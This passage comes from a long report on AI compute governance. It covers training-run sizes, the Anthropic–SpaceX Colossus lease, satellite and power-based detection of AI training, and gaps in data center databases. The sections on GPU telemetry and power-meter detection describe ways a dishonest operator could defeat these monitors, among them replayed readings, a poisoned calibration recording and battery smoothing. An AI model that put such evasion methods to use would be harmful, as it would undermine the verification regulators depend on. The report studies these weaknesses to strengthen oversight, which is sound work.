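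Researchers also use R&D compute to try out new methods in many smaller runs, most of which never lead to a product. In earlier work, Epoch AI found that experiments and other research took up most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, with only a minority going to final training runs, and that other AI companies show the same pattern. A company with a large fleet can also train several models at once. Epoch AI estimates that one million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous runs the size of GPT-4's.

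Anthropic estimated that R&D done by AI used about 12% of its R&D compute during July 13–20, 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company wants other developers to publish such figures too, and explains its approach in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

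Reinforcement learning lowers the operation count because the model has to write long attempts at each task one token at a time, and the speed of the accelerators' memory often limits this more than their arithmetic does. A cluster can therefore spend weeks on reinforcement learning while performing far fewer operations than it would in pretraining. Some capacity is also idle, since a company needs enough accelerators for its busiest hours and some spares for breakdowns.

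Together, these uses can account for nearly all of the gap. The table starts with Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Only the first two rows are based on estimates of Anthropic's own compute, and the last three are guesses chosen to show how quickly the total falls.

| Step | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's compute at 35% utilization | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 60% of it for R&D | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
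| One-fifth of R&D for final training runs | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Three models sharing that equally | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

None of the guesses is extreme, and the result is within 30% of 10²⁶. But other guesses, such as one large model instead of three, would give a much bigger run on the same hardware.

### Training at more than one site

The formula assumes that a training run uses only one site, but a run can use several. Engineers commonly put copies of a model on different groups of accelerators, which each process a share of the data and then combine their updates. These groups can be in different cities, linked by fiber-optic cables, but the connection is slower than inside a building, so they may have to exchange updates less often. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because distant sites can generate the model's attempts at tasks and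 send them to the site that updates the model.

Project Rainier, which Amazon built to supply Anthropic, extends beyond one site. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. An Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, probably belongs to the project too. In 90 days at 35% utilization, the Indiana campus alone could perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the two sites together could perform 3.6 × 10²⁷. Anthropic uses both sites, but this doesn't establish that it trained any single model on both.

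A training run may also use accelerators at other sites, so a developer's total compute gives a better upper limit on the run's size than one site's ceiling does. The ceiling is not a lower limit either, since the run may use only a small part of the site.

### Getting more from the same compute

A model's training compute, even if known exactly, is an uncertain guide to what the model can do, because researchers keep finding algorithms and training data that achieve the same result with fewer operations. They often describe the gain as a multiplier on compute. With a multiplier of three, 10²⁶ operations are as useful as 3 × 10²⁶ were before.

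Nesov roughly estimates that methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to train an equally good model by a factor of three. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is also a guess, Anthropic could now train a model as good with 10²⁶. Colossus 2 at its June size could finish that training in a day and a half in 8-bit precision, or three days in 16-bit.

A single multiplier can be misleading because many methods help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new model design might improve efficiency by only 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations but by four times at 10²⁵. A developer limited to small runs would gain little from that design, even if it knew every detail. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore still depends on having a large cluster.

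Companies also get large improvements after pretraining. Kaplan compared models using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but the models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

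Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of better algorithms. The two companies also measured loss on different data, and the index scores came from tests with different settings. But the Sonnet comparison is within one company, and it shows that a model can improve a good deal without a better pretraining run.

The evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Progress on measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

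### What compute still predicts

Inside a company, compute remains a good predictor of pretraining loss as long as the method stays the same. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger run. An outsider who knows only the size of the cluster can't do this, because the curve depends on the company's data and algorithms.

A company's total compute also limits how many experiments it can run, and so how quickly it can find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

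software progress ∝ labor⁰·⁵⁵ × (R&D compute)⁰·⁴⁵

where labor can be human or AI. Doubling R&D compute without adding labor would make progress 37% faster, and ten times the compute would make it 2.8 times as fast. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli cuts this to less than half by assuming that Anthropic also expanded its R&D compute to keep up with its more productive researchers. The exact exponents are uncertain, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

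This helps explain why Anthropic's spending grew so much while most of its training runs stayed under 10²⁶. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Spending was a much better sign of how many users Anthropic could serve and how much research it could do than of how large its training runs were.

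Anthropic considers compute worth tracking and calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This claim is reasonable for a company's total compute, which takes large buildings and a great deal of power, but much weaker for a single model. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35% utilization would take about 18,600 H100-equivalents, or roughly 7,300 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. The B300s would need only 17 MW of IT power, less than 2% of what Colossus 2 had in June.

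backslashN sees this as very bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be under watch. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and the most capable models may still need well over 10²⁶ operations. But a further threefold gain in efficiency would reduce the 17 MW to less than 6 MW, below the 10 MW or so that satellites can reliably detect. A developer with a site that small would struggle to discover the necessary methods by itself, since that takes experiments on a far larger scale. It could still use methods that someone else had published or that it had stolen.

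## Who uses a data center, and for what

An estimate of a site's computing power applies to the whole building, which may serve several companies. To find out who uses it and for what, an outsider may have to identify the landowner, the building's operator, the owner of the accelerators, any tenants, and the models they run. At Colossus 2, all of these are known, at least in part:

| Role | At Colossus 2 | Main evidence |
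|---|---|---|
| Landowner | MZX Tech LLC, an affiliate of SpaceX | Land and utility records |
| Building operator | SpaceX, through the former xAI | Company statements |
| Owner of the accelerators | SpaceXAI | Company statements |
| Users in summer 2026 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool | SpaceX's prospectus and company announcements |
| Models | Grok 5 (in training in May 2026) and Anthropic's Claude | SpaceX's prospectus and press reports |

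None of these names came from satellite images. The user can be uncertain even when one company owns the site and designs the chips. Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips at Google's Omaha data center but gives the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Google could equally be using some of the building for its other products or renting it to cloud customers.

### Anthropic's lease at the Colossus sites

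On May 20, 2026, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and had agreed to rent capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic, a competitor. The software developer Willison (2026) posted the passage the same day. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

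Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the three-year total, but the firm commitment was much smaller. The newsletter article *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that on May 28 Elon Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period. At the full price, 180 days would cost about $7.5 billion, a sixth of the three-year total.

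The companies have since changed the terms. Anthropic's stock market filing in October describes two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The earliest notice dates are in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the first could end in early April. Cape Fear Advisors found these terms only in Anthropic's filing. Since June, SpaceX has written that its agreements run for "a number of months" before either side can give notice.

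SpaceX has also stopped naming the tenant in some of its reporting. "Customer B" provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*).

Both companies published these details while preparing to sell shares to the public. A privately held owner and tenant could have kept the whole arrangement confidential. The lease makes SpaceX a compute provider, so it now has billing records for Anthropic's use of the site, but still no one outside the company keeps records of SpaceX's own work on Grok.

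### What images alone would have suggested

xAI converted an existing building into the Colossus 2 data center for its own models, and satellite images showed chillers, dry coolers and batteries accumulating beside it. An analyst with only those images would naturally have concluded that xAI was preparing for much larger Grok training runs. This was partly right, since Grok 5 was in training there.

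Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user from June 2026, when it estimates the site's IT power rose from 490 to 946 MW. The new cooling equipment would have looked the same whichever company's models ran inside. Once a data center is operating, vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity, and the Federation of American Scientists considers them evidence only that staff are probably there.

The original rent gives a rough idea of how large the mistake would have been. At Anthropic's estimated 2024 price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, and with about 730 hours in a month, it would pay for:

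$1.25 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 730) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Colossus 2 had a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June. The lease also covers the first Colossus site, and rental prices have changed, but even at twice the rental price, Anthropic would have had about 440,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst relying on images would have attributed all of this leased capacity to SpaceX and left it out of Anthropic's total.

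*SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Reflection AI, another AI developer, also agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. Epoch AI's August entry for Colossus 2 doesn't list Reflection AI as a user, but the company may be using another site, or its capacity may not have been ready. A list of users can go out of date much faster than an estimate of power, because tenants can arrive or leave without any construction.

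### The skeptical argument

Skeptics can argue that estimates of a building's power have little value for overseeing AI:

1. To oversee AI development, a government needs to know what accelerators a company has, what work they do, and what safeguards the company uses.
2. The accelerators, the work and the safeguards are all indoors.
3. Nobody can learn about them by observing the building from outside.
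4. Outside observation therefore can't supply what oversight needs.

In late 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim argued more narrowly that satellite images have limited value for tracking the spread of computing power, because analysts can't easily tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. Heim also led the proposal to regulate AI through compute providers.

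The Federation agrees that images can't show GPUs, but says they provide independent evidence of construction and visible equipment, and allow broad estimates of capacity. For example, it inferred that a substation at the first Colossus site could supply about 150 MW, because the substation was about the same size as another for which MLGW had published that capacity. The estimate was broadly right, but it wasn't a blind test, because MLGW had already announced its plan to deliver another 150 MW.

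The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Federation concludes that images are better for verifying construction than for measuring computing power or indoor activity. Pilz and Heim's doubts about power now seem too pessimistic for installed capacity, since Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Their doubts are more justified for power consumption, which an ordinary image barely shows.

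Doubts about chip type have held up best. Computing power per megawatt varies about fivefold between chips, and analysts usually identify the type from company statements or purchasing records. Without knowing the type, they can't reliably convert electrical power into computing power or a number of chips. Outside estimates have become useful largely because analysts combine images with documents.

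The first premise of the skeptical argument is therefore too strong for some purposes. A government can learn a lot from capacity alone about how much computing power a rival could have, but almost nothing about whether a company tested a dangerous model before using it.

The second premise is true, but the third doesn't follow from it. Cooling equipment limits how many accelerators a building can run, and the accelerators leave records before anyone installs them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through their supply chain, which is narrow enough to monitor, rather than relying on the detection of secret data centers. So the skeptical conclusion is wrong about accelerators. Whether it is right about the work they do depends on how much a building's power use or heat reveals.

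### What power and heat reveal over time

When a company trains a large model, thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, roughly once a second. When a company runs a finished model for users, called inference, requests arrive irregularly, so the fluctuations in power use across many servers partly cancel out.

The one-second cycle is not visible in hourly data. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems, describes training as a steady load at the hourly scale, with accelerators running at or near their rated power for days or months. In measurements from cloud data centers cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), training left about 3% headroom below the maximum power rating, compared with about 21% for inference.

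An outsider would struggle to use that difference. A site using 97% of its capacity draws about 1.23 times as much power as one using 79%, but estimates of capacity are usually off by a factor of 1.4. An analyst who overestimated a training cluster's capacity could therefore mistake it for an inference cluster. The outsider would also need the site's power readings, which utilities rarely release. Even steady power use wouldn't prove that a site was training models, because Bitcoin mines also run steadily and a company can fill the quiet hours of an inference cluster with work that isn't urgent.

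Heat reveals even less about the kind of work. Coolant, pipes and walls absorb and release heat slowly, so a one-second cycle would mostly disappear before it reached the outside. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running, but SatVu, which advertises them, does not claim that they distinguish training from inference.

### Experiments inside the server

Researchers have had much more success with measurements taken close to the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings from the built-in monitoring on Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, and fitted a classifier that was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a run was training.

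They then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the classifier on each disguise, leaving that disguise out of the classifier's training data. Its average accuracy was about 92%, but only 43% against the hardest disguise, which mixed small training updates with inference. Classifiers fitted to one data center GPU were more than 90% accurate on another, but those fitted to consumer GPUs often scored below 50% on data center models.

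A bigger problem for a regulator is that the operator's software collects the readings. A dishonest company could replay old readings from permitted work, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 GPU so that they didn't have to rely on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen.

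Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's parameters. Memory speed probably limits this step more than arithmetic does, so the GPU briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to hide training, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The method that was hardest to detect changed only a small set of parameters between long stretches of inference. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

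*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that needs no examples of training workloads. An inspector records the operator's declared work, such as inference, and the detector later flags anything that doesn't resemble it. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

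The detector's weak point is the recording the inspector uses to calibrate it. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the five-second segments in that recording would exceed it. Adding 18 segments of training to the recording's 340 made training 5% of the total and raised the threshold. In one test where training ran alongside inference, the detector then missed all of the training and gave no false alarms that might have warned the inspector. A dishonest operator would therefore have needed to add only 90 seconds of training to a half-hour recording.

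The model in this experiment had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Both studies with current probes also used a single GPU, so they don't show how well the method would work across a cluster.

### Detecting training from a facility's power meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether training could be detected by metering a whole facility's power supply. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated a facility where a single training run used 90% of the power for AI work and compared it with the same facility running inference.

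Their method divides a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Training produces a strong signal near one cycle per second. The frequency drifts as hardware slows or speeds up, and the path can follow it. The simulated inference spreads its fluctuations over many frequencies, so no path scores highly. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm in 1% of five-minute recordings. A day has 288 such periods, so one site would still have about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a day, which reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day-long run.

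The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Monthly electricity bills and even 15-minute meter readings are far too coarse.

An operator could hide the cycle by varying how much work the accelerators do between exchanges. The most effective version hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the method still detected 87% of these runs within a day. In a small experiment on a real GPU, this disguise also required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

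Batteries are a harder problem, and the simulation left them out. A battery system that discharges during each burst of calculation and recharges during each pause could make the load look flat without slowing the training. Epoch AI found in satellite images that Colossus 2 already has a large battery facility connected to the building. Companies may install such systems simply to steady their power supply. A regulator could place the meter between the batteries and the accelerators, but that requires access to the site.

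Work other than training can also trigger the detector, because servers that process large batches of prompts may follow a similarly regular cycle. Even a correct detection wouldn't show which model was being trained, so a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether SpaceX, Anthropic or Cursor was doing the training at Colossus 2.

| Study | Position of the sensor | Readings per second | Evidence | Who could take the measurement |
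|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the GPU | 1 | Nine GPU models | The operator, or a regulator with trusted hardware |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | On a GPU's power cable | 10 million | One H200 | An inspector with access to the server |
| Kimpson | On a GPU's power cable | About 200,000 | One H200 | An inspector with access to the server |
| Kimpson and colleagues | On the facility's power supply | 20 (2 are enough) | Simulation | A utility, or a regulator with its own meter |

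Journalists and residents outside the fence can't get any of these measurements. The facility meter comes closest to being accessible, because it could sit where power enters the site, but it is the only one of the four methods that nobody has tested on real equipment.

The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as companies get more out of the computing they use for inference. Reinforcement learning already combines the two, because the model generates its attempts at tasks by inference during training. Neither study that used a current probe included reinforcement learning.

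The third premise of the skeptical argument therefore holds in practice for workloads when the observer is an ordinary outsider. A regulator with a fast, well-placed power meter might do considerably better.

### What no outside signal shows

Some of the most important facts about an AI company's work have no known signature in a building's power, heat or appearance:

- A site's size sets only a ceiling on training compute, and a model's abilities also depend on data and algorithms.
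- Safety tests mostly consist of giving a model tasks and examining its answers. To the accelerators, this is ordinary inference. As Heim and colleagues noted, even a compute provider would need the developer's code and data to confirm a particular test.
- A company can use an unreleased model internally for months, for instance to write software or do research. The accelerators do the same kind of work whether the requests come from employees or from customers.
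- Satellite images can show fences and entrances, but a thief can copy a model's files over a network. Protection against this depends on software, access rules and staff, none of which can be assessed from the outside of a building.

People inside the company can provide some of this information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programs as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including those about models and how companies develop them. To check test results, an inspector would also need to confirm that the model the company tested is the one it uses. Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved could help, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

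## How many data centers are missed

Estimates of power, chips and users cover only the data centers that someone has already found. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers less than half of the world's AI computing power.

A data center can be missing from a list like this because nobody has researched it yet, because it is too small, or because its owner is trying to keep it secret. A site nobody has researched may be in plain view, and its owner may even have announced it. A very small site may look no different from an office or a supermarket. More research would add most of the unresearched sites but few of the very small ones, and even many more satellite images might not reveal a secret one.

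### Dividing known sites by chip sales

Nobody can count missing data centers directly, so Epoch AI works backward from the chips. It adds up the computing power at the sites in its database and compares that with its estimate of all the AI chips sold:

coverage = H100-equivalents at known sites ÷ H100-equivalents sold worldwide

When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI estimated that these sites had 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. It gave this share as about 15%, although the rounded numbers come to 17%. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the figure for March 2026, and *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives the one for July.

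| Date | Sites in the database | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% (2.5 million of about 15 million) |
| March 31, 2026 | | 26% (5.2 million of 20.2 million) |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 | 46% (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |

Liang also put the 60-odd sites in July at about 12 million H100-equivalents. If that were 27% of the world's total, the total would be 44 million, more than twice the March figure. The 12 million almost certainly includes buildings still under construction.

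The jump between July and September is too large to come mainly from new buildings opening. Epoch AI added about 25 sites to its list, most of which had probably been visible already. The next 13 sites raised coverage by only two points, partly because manufacturers kept selling chips in the meantime.

Even a complete list of working data centers would account for less than 100% of the chips sold, because some of those chips are not yet installed. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more. Its world total grew from about 15 million to 20.2 million in roughly five months. At that pace, chips sold in the latest three months make up about a sixth of the total. If those chips are not yet in use and the coverage estimate doesn't correct for the delay,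 46% of the chips sold would be about 55% of the chips in use.

Based on the interval for December, the database could be missing anywhere from a fifth to more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Independent errors at individual sites can't explain a range this wide. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If those errors were independent, they would mostly cancel out over 99 sites, and the combined power would be accurate to within about 10%.

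Most of the uncertainty must therefore come from the number of chips sold, or from errors that many sites share. For example, an analyst who assumes that one Google building has newer TPUs than it does will probably do the same for the others. Such errors tend to persist from one estimate to the next, so the rise in coverage is more certain than its level.

### Who owns the missing computing power

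At the end of March, about 15 million H100-equivalents were missing from the database. *How to Catch a GPU* (Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to a particular company. (The paper calls these units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents.) Epoch AI assigned 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "Other" owners.

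Even if all 4.5 million were at sites missing from the database, the remaining 10.5 million, or 70% of the missing chips, would belong to companies that Epoch AI can name, mainly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Some of those chips had not yet been installed, but most were probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI hadn't researched.

Epoch AI also leaves some sites out on purpose. It prioritizes the largest sites, with a lower size threshold outside the United States, and mostly excludes data centers that opened before 2024. It includes planned sites only if they are under construction and reasonably likely to be finished.

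Most of the "Other" owners are also known. Epoch AI thinks the most important are smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. CoreWeave alone had 850 MW of active capacity. Its 2024 figures imply 1,472 watts per GPU, so that capacity would support about 580,000 H100s, a sixth of the "Other" total. The share would be larger if CoreWeave had newer chips. The "Other" category also includes national laboratories and companies that buy their own machines.

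Smuggled chips are harder to trace because Nvidia's sales figures presumably count them under their first buyer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling adds up to millions of chips.

### Many sites under 100 megawatts

Epoch AI warns that there are many data centers smaller than 100 MW, which could together hold a lot of computing power. Its 99 sites have a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, according to Epoch AI's overview, or about 159 MW each. If the missing sites have as much computing power per megawatt as the known ones, the coverage estimate implies how many there would be at a given size:

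missing IT power = 15.7 GW × (1 − coverage) ÷ coverage

| Coverage | Missing IT power | Sites of 100 MW | Sites of 50 MW | Sites of 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36.6 GW | 370 | 730 | 3,700 |
| 46% | 18.4 GW | 180 | 370 | 1,800 |
| 79% | 4.2 GW | 40 | 80 | 420 |

Older chips do less work per megawatt, so the same amount of computing would take more power and more sites. Still, most of the missing capacity is probably not in 10 MW buildings. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers of any kind above 10 MW. Even allowing for growth since then, and for their warning that this was probably an undercount, 1,800 small AI sites would be a large addition.

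A few hundred sites of 50 to 100 MW is much easier to believe, because ERCOT's April snapshot showed 157 data centers and crypto mines of 25 to 75 MW in Texas alone.

Even if a public database misses a 50 MW data center, the local utility and the office that handles its permits know about it. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI similarly said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that insiders have a lot of proprietary data that many other people lack.

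Coverage is also much better for the largest data centers. Epoch AI believes its database includes most of the sites that have held, or will hold, the record for computing power from 2024 through 2028. The database is therefore a good source for identifying the largest data center, but it is poorly suited to estimating a country's total computing power.

### The smallest site an image can reveal

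The main evidence on how size affects detection comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the sample size, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If the sample included ten large sites, a classifier that found all ten could still miss up to a quarter of such sites in general (at 95% confidence). With a hundred large sites, that upper limit would fall to 3%.

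They don't give the rate of false alarms either. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms, roughly the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide in 2023. Someone would have to check each false alarm in detailed images.

The four sites it missed were the only ones in the sample below 10 MW, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The detection limit could be anywhere in that gap, or above it for buildings with an unusual design. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure is based on this one analysis and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort. The limit can also be higher in practice: SynMax missed the early work at the 40 MW project near Glasgow.

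Their physical explanation gives the figure some independent support. Large cooling plants are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller data centers use the same equipment as ordinary buildings. They assume an H100-equivalent needs roughly a kilowatt.

| Size | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3% of smaller ones |
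| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of all commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small, but a chiller doesn't, because a supermarket might have one. A 100 kW data center fits in a 12-meter container.

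Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A utility would notice a customer that draws 10 MW day and night, but the customer could be a paper mill, a smelter or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mining sites that the US Energy Information Administration has identified. A 100 kW AI cluster is hard to distinguish from the huge number of ordinary businesses that use similar amounts of power.

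The limit is also better stated in megawatts than in chips. Nvidia's Rubin generation provides about 3,540 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, so a 10 MW site full of Rubins would have about 35,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 3 MW, making it smaller than the largest site Clymer's classifier missed.

### Horinger and the view into China

Epoch AI notes that permit rules vary widely around the world. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what analysts can do without permit records.

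Huawei's data center project in Hohhot was public from the start. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported a groundbreaking ceremony for the 398-hectare site on October 8, 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to the same day.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI examined detailed satellite images of the campus's three zones. All three have nearly identical three-story buildings, so building shape didn't help identify which zones held powerful AI chips. They excluded the northern zone as unlikely to hold such chips because it had far fewer cooling towers. Using the cooling model, they estimated 286 MW of IT power for the four finished buildings in the other zones.

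Chinese documents gave details that the images could not. Huawei's material describes servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggests that much of the campus is for AI. A local government notice from around September 23, 2026, announced a "completion acceptance filing" for one building. Epoch AI expects that building to start operating in late December, allowing three more months for installing servers.

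Estimating the chips required more guesswork. Cottier and Bye assumed each building contains the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. Epoch AI also assumed that 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the Horinger New Area as a whole. Huawei's buildings could easily be fuller or emptier than the district's average.

The estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents in the three buildings already operating, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is precise enough to compare the site with Colossus 2, which had about 14 times as much computing power, but not to rank China's largest sites. The interval includes Epoch AI's central estimates for two others, 53,000 at Huawei's Wuhu site and 123,000 at Ulanqab.

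Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at the Ulanqab site as "possibly" ByteDance's. Its timeline for the site relies on images, the cooling model and general data about chips, and uses no company disclosures.

These three sites have about 257,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributed to China in March. The database may also include smaller Chinese sites, but China's total has grown since March. So coverage of China is probably well below the world average, even though Cottier and Bye report searching the country's main data center hubs broadly.

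Official statistics provide a rough check on the Chinese total. China Daily reported that Inner Mongolia had 297,000 petaflops (1 petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) of "intelligent" computing power by May 2026, about one-seventh of China's total. That suggests about 2.1 million petaflops nationally, which equals 1.05 million H100s if officials count 8-bit operations and 2.1 million if they count 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's total of 1.12 million is close to the 8-bit figure but only about half the 16-bit one. However, regional totals don't show where individual data centers are, and local officials have a reason to report big numbers.

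An analyst who searches satellite images for pale, flat-roofed rectangles could also miss data centers that look different. *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), an AFP story published in The Star, describes Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou province, as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and a multi-arched bridge.

A state can also limit what outside analysts see by refusing drones access to its airspace. Satellites can photograph a site without the government's permission, but analysts can't count on a thermal drone flight over Inner Mongolia like the one over Meta's tents in Ohio.

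Detailed satellite images of Horinger are also infrequent. Epoch AI has seven, the latest from August 2026. The first building looked complete on February 24, 2025, and its cooling fans were turning on June 11, so it could have opened at any time in those three and a half months.

### Deliberately hidden sites

All these limits assume the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that analysts could find most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They don't think anyone can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect a site of 100,000 to be difficult to hide, but not impossible.

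These judgments don't come from tests. Koopmanschap and Barten say deliberate hiding has not been studied enough. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that public researchers can't. Workers at a hidden site could also report it, and larger sites need more workers.

Chip sales set a rough upper limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI hasn't linked to a particular company. That would leave on the order of a million untraced, so a secret cluster built from those chips couldn't be larger than that.

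This limit applies only to chips whose owner is unknown. Knowing that Google or Microsoft bought a million chips doesn't show which buildings they are in, so a company with well-documented purchases could have an undisclosed site that this method would miss. The limit also rises as manufacturers sell more chips, unless researchers trace the new ones.

A large training run also needs far fewer than a million H100-equivalents. About 18,600 would be enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations, and a hidden site of that size is well within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out.

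## Legal duties to report large computing clusters

A law can require a company to report a data center that outsiders would struggle to find or measure. Whether the law covers a self-built data center depends on what triggers the duty to report.

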